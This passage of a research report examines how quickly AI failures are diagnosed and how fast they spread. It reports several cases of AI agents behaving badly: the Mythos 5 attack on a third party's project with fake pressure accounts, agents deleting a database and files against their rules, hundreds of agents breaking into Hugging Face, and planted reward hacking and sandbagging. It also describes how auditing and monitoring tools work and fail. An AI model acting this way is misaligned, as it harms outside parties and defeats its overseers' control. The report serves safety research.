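- **April 2026.** The programmer Simon Willison published the wording of the Codex instruction for GPT-5.5 on 28 April. As Willison (2026) quotes it, Codex must not mention goblins, trolls, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

A programmer who found unexpected mentions of goblins in the output of ordinary software could search the source code for the word and probably find the cause in minutes. A network's weights contain no such text, so OpenAI's staff looked for patterns in what the model wrote. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which made these mentions about 78 times as common per response with the setting as without it. If they had merely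 reflected an internet trend, they should have been spread more evenly.

The staff then used Codex to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The answers came from *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward for a nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

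OpenAI had applied the reward only when the "Nerdy" setting was on, but as mentions of goblins became more common with the setting during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Ordinary code would rarely present this puzzle, because a rule with that condition would have no effect when the setting was off, and anyone could read the condition. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the company then reused answers written by the model as examples for later training, which made the habit stronger and more general. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further work added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

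The last step was the weakest because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, and its account includes no training run in which only the reward differed. The drop in goblins after OpenAI retired "Nerdy" confirms where most of them appeared, but not why they spread. The explanation is probably right, though OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" it.

OpenAI found the cause between three and six months after the first measurement, but the work itself may have taken few hours. OpenAI describes no search between the November check and the arrival of GPT-5.4. When staff did investigate, they either found the link to "Nerdy" quickly enough to retire that setting by mid-March, or retired it for another reason. So the case is weak evidence that opacity makes a determined search take months. It better supports the view that people cannot tell from a harmless-looking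 symptom how far a fault has spread, and so have no reason to hurry.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began to report that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. None of them altered the model's weights, though it had looked as if the company had weakened the model.

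| Change | Start | End | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The change that lasted longest, at 34 days, needed the least diagnosis because Anthropic had made it on purpose. It had lowered the default effort level from high because the model sometimes thought for so long at that setting that the screen seemed frozen. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and the company spent most of the 34 days deciding what to do. It first tried to make the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and it eventually returned the default to high.

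Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the 26 March bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools.

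The fault was in readable code, so opacity in the strict sense did not cause that delay. Anthropic later gave the faulty change and the related code to Claude Opus 4.7, which found the bug by reading them, although the older Opus 4.6 did not. The bug had also got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product.

The difficulty of reproducing the bug explains much more of the delay. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated internal experiment on Anthropic's servers made it harder to reproduce. So did a change in how the tool displayed the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

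Overlap between the changes also made diagnosis harder, but only the first two overlapped, for twelve days from 26 March to 7 April. The third started after both had ended. The changes looked like one decline because each affected different users on a different schedule.

The network did add to the delay by making the fault harder to notice. An ordinary program that kept losing its working memory would probably crash or return an obvious error, but the model kept producing plausible work of lower quality. Because quality varies between users and tasks anyway, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal feedback, so it took longer to recognize that there was a specific fault to search for.

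The third change was a new instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. The instruction was easy to understand, but nobody could tell from reading it that the model would write worse code. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. The engineers found the effect by *ablation*, which means removing one part at a time and measuring what changes. They removed lines of the instructions and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop, and they reversed the change four days after its release. Because they could rerun the model at will, the search was easy once they had chosen a test that could detect the problem.

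### Replaying an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent almost three months on the harder question of why a model had attacked a third party. In a passage that Willison quotes from its technical paper, AISI reports that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 test attempts, between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

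UK AISI's *Incident Report* dates the detection to 28 July, when the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That access explained how the model could reach the maintainer, but not why it attacked.

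The model had referred to the maintainer as a "persona", so it may have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the task from just before the model submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software condenses a model's work so far into a summary from which the model continues. The investigators produced such a summary for that point and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

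After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A simple mistake about the maintainer therefore cannot fully explain the attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues think a form of "motivated reasoning" is more likely, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

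The investigators built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 0 to 8 per cent.

The investigators could change what the models read, but not how they had been trained. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they call their evidence "relatively indirect" because they had no details of how the companies trained the models. The diagnosis was therefore good enough to reject one explanation and warn other testers, but not to choose a way to repair the models.

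A replay is informative only if the model behaves as it would in the real situation, and this will probably become harder to ensure as newer models get better at noticing tests. In 89 per cent of the simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning made-up results, so the investigators left it out of the replay experiments. More recent Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the investigators could not tell whether the models had improved.

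The investigators also relied on the model's written reasoning, which they considered crucial to understanding the incident even though they could not check it against what went on inside the model.

The institute released both the full report and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) on 23 October, 87 days after detection. The partial diagnosis took at most that long, because the 87 days include the time to write the report, build the 100 scenarios and agree with Anthropic on who could read the unedited records. The investigators also had less reason to hurry than an operator would, because they had no spreading failure to stop.

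Anthropic had four incidents of its own in cybersecurity tests, and the explanation again had two parts. The first was an ordinary configuration error that had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched its stored records for similar cases, and reports that Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them without finding another as serious. Complete, searchable records of what an agent did are an advantage that investigators of most human accidents don't have, but investigators still have to find out separately why the model acted as it did.

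### How long developers take to close an issue

Individual cases cannot show whether learned components generally take longer to diagnose than ordinary code. Two studies come closer. Both use data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems as *issues*, and measure how long issues took to close after they were opened.

*Comparative analysis of real issues in open-source machine learning projects* (Lai, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) compares 147 machine-learning issues with 147 other issues from the same projects. The search started from 4,524 projects that apply machine learning. An issue counted as a machine-learning one if its title contained a term from the field and its fix involved a file that used one of three common machine-learning libraries.

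| Time to close | Machine-learning issues | Other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter, up to | 5 days | 2 days |
| Median | 25 days | 11 days |
| Slowest quarter, from | 105 days | 56 days |
| Mean | 101 days | 61 days |

A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.01), but it is small compared with the variation within each group. In a randomly chosen pair of issues, one from each group, the machine-learning issue would have taken longer about 59 per cent of the time.

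The fixes were about the same size, with medians of 88 and 80 lines of code, so the extra time probably did not go into writing code. Lai and colleagues suggest that developers spent it retraining, locating the fault or asking for details missing from the original report, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They expected problems with training and training data to take longest, but found no significant difference between categories, though some categories were very small.

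The other study found no significant difference in time (*p* = 0.423). Morovati and colleagues examined 386 closed issues from 40 systems, identified 109 machine-learning bugs, and compared these with the other bugs. The machine-learning bugs took more rounds of changes and more people to fix. The times may be similar because developers gave these bugs priority, in which case they would have done more work in the same calendar time. Morovati and colleagues had no record of the hours anyone spent.

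The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the second study, a randomly chosen machine-learning bug would take longer than another bug about 53 per cent of the time. With samples this small, 53 and 59 per cent could easily reflect the same underlying difference.

It is unclear how far either result reflects opacity. About half of the machine-learning bugs that Morovati and colleagues studied showed up as crashes, which usually come with an error message that points to a line of code. Many of the faults were in the readable code that builds, trains or runs a network. The sample of Lai and colleagues also includes requests for improvements, and some of its slowest issues were slow only because they were unimportant. A more serious problem is that both studies cover only closed issues, so they would miss any fault that is still open because nobody could explain it.

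The times for the machine-learning issues vary widely. They fit a lognormal curve with a spread of about 2.3, compared with 1 in the earlier worked example. If diagnosis times varied that much, the window would have to be about 41 times the median diagnosis time, instead of 5.2 times, to keep the risk of missing it to 5 per cent. Diagnosis times probably vary less, because the issue times also include waiting for someone to be free to work on them. The other issues have a spread of about 2.5, so the long tail is not specific to learned components.

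A proper estimate of diagnosis time would need records that separate waiting from work and give dates for onset, detection and confirmed cause. About 50 comparable cases would be enough to estimate the spread of diagnosis times to within roughly 20 per cent. Companies are starting to disclose more incidents, but often before they have an explanation. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to publish cases of misbehaviour sooner, whether or not it had fully explained them. One of the first described an unreleased model that wrote summaries from which it would later continue and, in 27 cases during training, included instructions to manipulate itself. Early disclosure gives other developers more warning, but it won't show how long diagnosis takes unless companies add the date on which they found the cause.

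## Can interpretability tools and AI investigators make diagnosis faster?

AI investigators can already trace many faults in cloud services to their source within 15 minutes. Other tools find the step at which a team of AI agents went wrong, or show part of what a network computes. The goblin and Mythos 5 investigations were slow because people could see what the model did, but not what in its training had caused it. Few of the tools address that question directly, and investigators still have to check the answers.

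### Looking inside the network

*Interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a much larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

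An investigator who runs the failing input through this tool gets a list of active features. The list suggests what the network was representing, but it doesn't show which features caused the failure. *Feature attribution* estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

Circuit tracing also maps how the features act on one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

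1. They trained a replacement network with 30 million features to imitate the original.
2. For one prompt, they computed which features influenced which others, and dropped the minor ones. The result is an *attribution graph*.
3. They grouped related features by hand.
4. They suppressed or swapped a group in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

For example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

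Diagnosis requires the fourth step because the graph describes the replacement network and may not match the original. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small fraction of the model's computation.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) attribute to the same team an estimate that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. If unsuccessful graphs take just as long, researchers spend four to eight hours for each useful one.

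Patel and colleagues cut most of this by having a language model group the features from their descriptions. A graph of about 80 features cost 3 to 6 cents, and one of about 585 cost 61 cents. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found the intermediate step in 97. They also annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, which would have taken at least 1,000 hours by hand at the earlier rate. A second model chose ten of these for people to review, and two proved interesting. But they tested only one small model, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to show known structure. *ADAG (2026)* automates more of the process, including checks on the explanations, with the aim of reaching larger models.

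Human effort per graph may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle. A harder problem is that each graph explains only one output after one prompt. An AI agent may write many thousands of words before it does something harmful, so someone must first decide which words to trace. The graph also doesn't show how training made the network work the way it does, which an engineer needs to know to repair the training.

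### Training data, written reasoning and questions

To trace a behaviour to its training, engineers look for examples or rewards that would have encouraged it. OpenAI's staff did this for the goblins, using a coding agent to compare the answers. The search can be quick if engineers know what to look for, but the only firm test is to retrain without the suspected cause.

Investigators can also use a network's activations to infer what it was trained on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method suits a fault from a short, narrow round of training, which leaves a clear trace. A habit that built up over several rounds, as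 the goblins did, would probably be harder to find.

Written reasoning is the easiest evidence to use, because an investigator can read the steps a model wrote before it acted. The UK AI Security Institute's investigators found Mythos 5's invalid arguments this way. But the institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves investigators less to read. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found in November that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. In May, the institute's *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had drawn on 25 expert interviews to assess the wider problem of how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate after an incident.

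Questioning the model takes minutes, but it may be unable to explain its behaviour accurately, or it may have been trained not to disclose it. Investigators can get around a refusal by *prefilling*, where they write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue, or by *user sampling*, where they have it write the user's next message instead of its own. One test model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When investigators had it write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

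### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers test these tools by planting a flaw in a model and asking investigators to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams found it. They contrast this with an experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which access to only a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

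Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

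| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and the results of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and an adjustment to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

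The best tools worked from outside the network. One of them, text completion, gives the model raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points with models that had the stronger training against confession. With the hardest models, which combined that training with example conversations, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

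Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. On a model that argued against AI regulation, they raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, they revealed relevant features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

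A tool can also slow an investigation. The adjustment for honesty often made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those instead of the real ones.

In each run, the investigator wrote 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it had to answer. At 100 tokens a second, this would take about four minutes, plus the time the tools needed. But the answer was a list of ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. People can often check a guess about behaviour by prompting the model, while checking ten guesses about a cause in training could require ten rounds of retraining.

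Current investigators may do better than these success rates, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. But the rates may be too high for real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely.

Finding a hidden behaviour is also closer to detection than to diagnosis. The experiment by Marks and colleagues comes closer to diagnosis because its target was an objective, which explains many separate behaviours.

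### Which agent went wrong, and when

When several AI agents work together, investigators first need to know which one made the mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. They looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

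Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, a little under half an hour per log, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them. In the first automated trials, with GPT-4o, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Random guessing would have found the right step in about 12 per cent of cases.

Results have improved a good deal since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-4o, but had it work backwards from the final failure, pick up to four suspect steps and judge whether correcting each one would have saved the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked newer models.

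| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, short logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, long logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs, best model on each measure | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs, best model on each measure | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half the dataset, so small differences between the last four rows mean little.

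Zheng and colleagues also found that a model may hold more information about the error than its answer contains. When asked, the small model Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14 per cent of the short logs, but a simple classifier they trained on its activations picked the right step in 48 per cent. Interpretability may therefore help get better answers from the investigator, as well as help examine the model that failed.

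What the operators recorded also makes a large difference. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases cannot be diagnosed reliably from outputs alone. In their own set of 220 failures, an AI investigator given only the outputs found the step that caused the failure in 17 per cent of cases. This rose to 30 per cent when it also had the inputs and a description of the system, and to 33 per cent when it could also rerun the system from a suspect step. Operators can get most of this improvement by keeping complete records before a failure occurs.

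The strict scores probably understate how useful the answers are. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* disputes the assumption that each failure has one correct attribution. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, engineers could reasonably repair either. Chen and colleagues blame the checker in such cases, because the task could still have been saved at that point. An answer that is a few steps off may also be good enough. On the long logs, the method that read each log in one go found the exact step in 4 per cent of cases, but came within five steps in 43 per cent.

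Training on past failures also helps. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model that, on a different dataset, identified the right agent in 81 per cent of cases and the right step in 63 per cent. Such a model needs labelled failures to train on, so it is most useful for kinds of failure that have happened before.

Automation saves a modest amount of time per failure, because people can read one of these logs in minutes. It matters more when there are thousands of logs or nobody is available to read them. The answer shows where an error occurred but doesn't explain it.

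### Root causes in cloud services

The best evidence of faster diagnosis in real operations comes from large online services, where a fault in one program often shows up as errors in another. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI investigator that Meta uses on its content ranking and recommendation systems. It produces a first useful hypothesis after a median of 7 minutes and a final conclusion after about 15. In the investigations that staff scored, it named the exact cause in 45 per cent and gave at least a useful direction in 60 per cent.

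Incidents took about 52 per cent less time from detection to mitigation when staff had this help. The comparison is observational, so the assisted incidents may have differed in other ways.

In *KRCA (2026)*, the Chinese video company Kuaishou reports a larger change. Its average time to locate a cause fell from about 52 minutes to 11.8 after it introduced its own AI investigator in October 2025. The system identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82 per cent of 483 incidents. The drop in time comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements during those months may have contributed.

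Engineers may not need to design AI investigators very carefully. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published investigators, which follow partly fixed procedures, with simple set-ups that let the model decide how to investigate. Across 90 test cases and three mid-tier models, the simple set-ups named the right cause first 65 to 77 per cent of the time, against 16 to 53 per cent for the published investigators. With stronger models, the simple set-ups reached up to 87 per cent.

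In one case, a shop's cart service failed because the inventory service was refusing its connections. The logs held 43 records of refused connections before the incident and 609 during it. A model given this evidence found the cause in a single call, but a fixed procedure with no step for reading logs would have missed it. Asking the models to reason longer improved accuracy by a few points at most and took up to seven times as long.

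These test cases favour the investigator in the same way the planted flaws do. Engineers caused the faults on purpose, and Bi and colleagues excluded cases in which they found no evidence of the fault in the data.

A correct answer may also rest on incomplete evidence. In *Cloud-OpsBench (2026)*, GPT-5 named the right cause in about 30 per cent of cases without collecting the evidence to confirm it. During an incident, staff have no known solution to check the answer against, so they must do the missing checks themselves or act on a guess. Ghosh and colleagues consider a plausible but unsupported answer worse than none, because it can divert the people investigating. Their system therefore must link each claim to current evidence and treat a failed query as missing information rather than proof that nothing is wrong.

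The earlier worked example gives an idea of how much such tools could help with a slower fault. It had a median diagnosis time of 120 hours and a recovery window of 24 hours, so people missed the window 94.6 per cent of the time. Suppose an AI investigator finds the cause almost at once in 45 per cent of cases, staff can recognise when it is right, and it doesn't delay diagnosis in the other cases. The risk would fall to 52 per cent. If it instead made every diagnosis 4.4 times faster, as at Kuaishou, the risk would be about 55 per cent. Both are large improvements, but the fallback in the same example reduced the risk to 9.5 per cent without speeding up diagnosis.

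Applying these rates to neural networks is also optimistic. Most cloud faults are in readable code, settings or machines, and the gains were measured on work that had taken less than an hour, rather than weeks. The gains apply most directly to failures like the Claude Code bug. Some incidents at Meta ended only after staff had repaired data or retrained a model, and faster diagnosis doesn't shorten that work.

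### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can now also search for the repair. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of failure to fix in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The failures included deception, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, measured the results and tried again.

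The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help.

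In another experiment, Anthropic ran nine of these agents in parallel on a different alignment problem. They did 800 hours of research in five days for about $18,000. One person working 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks to work that many hours. This is the strongest reason to expect that work on a fault in a model's training could take days instead of months.

However, the agents in the August experiment started with failures that public benchmarks could already measure. They could try one change after another and keep whatever improved the score, without having to learn why the original model deceived or flattered people. Before agents can work this way on a failure that nobody has characterised, someone has to notice it, decide what counts as an instance of it and build a test that separates it from normal behaviour.

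That preparation is harder for some failures than for others. Testing for goblins only requires counting words, and once OpenAI had that test, agents could in principle have tried many changes to the training in parallel. The Mythos 5 investigators needed a set of simulated scenarios, and some models recognised that these were simulations. A repair that scores well on such a test might only teach a model to behave when it suspects it is being tested. We therefore can't learn much from the August results about how long it takes to turn an unfamiliar failure into a measurable one. That step may become the longest part of the work as the rest gets faster.

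### If the failure gets faster too

The same advances may also make failures spread faster, because agents that work faster pass on their mistakes faster. If an investigator becomes four times faster but the recovery window becomes four times shorter, the investigator is no more likely to finish in time.

The overall effect can even be negative, because some parts of a response do not speed up. Let *D* be diagnosis time, *A* action time and *W* the recovery window, and assume that people detect the failure at once. If AI makes both diagnosis and spread *k* times faster but leaves action time unchanged, people recover only if

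*D*/*k* + *A* < *W*/*k*, which is the same as *D* + *kA* < *W*

The speed-up therefore has the same effect as multiplying the action time by *k*. Suppose that diagnosis takes 10 hours, action takes 4 and the window is 24, which leaves 10 hours to spare. If diagnosis and spread both become four times faster, diagnosis and action together take 6.5 hours, but the window shrinks to 6. Actions such as retraining, safety tests and human approval could stay slow, although AI may shorten some of them.

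Some failures will still spread slowly because the harm passes through human institutions, as in Maas's example of software that advises courts. Faster diagnosis clearly helps in those cases. The danger is greatest where agents hand work directly to other agents but repairs have to wait for people.

AI investigators can also add load to a system that is already failing. Ghosh and colleagues warn that they can overload monitoring services that engineers designed for people, who send far fewer queries. An investigator that keeps retrying a failed query adds to the load and may slow the services that staff need to find the fault. Meta's system therefore limits how many queries run at once and how often the investigator may retry.

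## How fast do failures spread, and how long do they go unnoticed?

An AI agent can delete a company's data in seconds. A slow component can cripple a larger service in minutes, hundreds of AI agents can adopt one another's bad behaviour within days, and a fault can pass from one model to the next over months. Failures often spread faster than people notice them. In two collections of incidents, most of them from AI systems, about half of the failures set off no alarm. In one collection, people took an average of 4.2 days to notice failures that set off no alarm.

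### Direct action on the world

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Two days later, the founder confirmed that the company had its data back (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*).

When the founder's side asked early on what had happened, the agent wrote that it had deleted the database on its own initiative to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Even if this explanation was correct, it came too late to prevent the deletion.

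The recovery window depended on how Railway, which hosted the database, had designed deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and irreversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too, so customers now have two days to reverse a command that an agent can give in seconds.

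Another agent, Claude Code, took a little longer, deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). If it worked at a steady rate, someone watching could have saved about 70 per cent of the files by stopping it after 30 seconds, without knowing why it was deleting them.

### Calls between software components

Many AI products combine several programs. One might search for documents, another might use them to write an answer, and a third might run tools such as a calculator or a booking system. Each program waits for results from others, so a fault in one can quickly delay the rest.

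*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studied 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Every incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented root cause, and either affected users or alerted the staff on call. Two researchers independently recorded where each failure began, how it spread and how people detected it.

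Ten of the incidents began with a tool that responded too slowly. In eight of these, the whole system's throughput fell by 60 to 80 per cent within minutes, because the program coordinating the work kept unfinished requests in memory and blocked new ones. Much of the 2003 blackout in North America and the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares also unfolded within minutes.

Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components and introduced 23 kinds of fault, running each test 100 times. Without protective measures, a failure reached an average of 3.8 components and affected 78 per cent of the requests in progress. These figures come from one small system outside live use, and they show how far failures spread, not how fast. Failures could spread more or less widely in larger systems, depending on how designers separate the parts. Microsoft, for example, found that most of the incidents it studied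 stayed within one endpoint, a single address at which a model answers requests.

### Messages between AI agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how a mistake spreads between agents by planting a single error in six widely used multi-agent frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents relied on it after each round of messages.

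In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the error, even where one agent's job was to review the others' work. The error spread one agent at a time when agents worked in a chain, but reached nearly all of them within three steps when they broadcast messages to one another.

In teams with one coordinating agent, errors spread much further when they began with the coordinator. They reached the whole team in both frameworks of this type, while errors that began with an ordinary worker had infection rates of only 10 per cent in one framework and 16 per cent in the other, because they could spread only if the coordinator accepted them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a similar result from a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction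 of earlier errors.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those for infectious disease. While few agents have the error, each step multiplies the expected number by about

1 − *δ* + *βρ*

Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the error after reading one message that contains it, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it. The connections between agents determine *ρ*, which is *n* − 1 in a group of *n* agents that all read one another. The error grows if *βρ* is greater than *δ*.

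For decentralised groups, they estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. In a group of five, the number of affected agents would multiply by about 2.5 at each early step. If the connections and the rate at which agents drop errors stayed the same, agents would have to reject the error more than 99 per cent of the time to stop this growth. The formula works less well for a one-way chain, where *ρ* is zero, because it predicts no growth even though the error still travels to the end.

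The experiment probably overstates how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message instead, it reached the final result in fewer than 12 per cent of runs in most settings.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems (2026)* cites research on medical agents in which decentralised groups absorbed local errors before they spread, while groups that shared a pool of information were the most vulnerable. This seems to contradict the result for broadcasting teams, but the two may be compatible, because a team in which every agent hears every message is in effect sharing a pool.

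These experiments measure how much work comes to depend on an error before someone corrects it. None of them gives a time in minutes, since one step can be a quick reply or hours of work. In one framework, Xie and colleagues counted 1.0 round of affected work when they intervened at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. Repair may therefore mean redoing a good deal of work as well as removing the original mistake.

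### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dated records exist of failures spreading between agents in this incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

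OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted the first message on what became their main message board, and more than 50 agents joined within hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, less than three days after the first message, roughly 700 agents were taking part in the attack. About 1,200 had joined the board by the end of 13 July.

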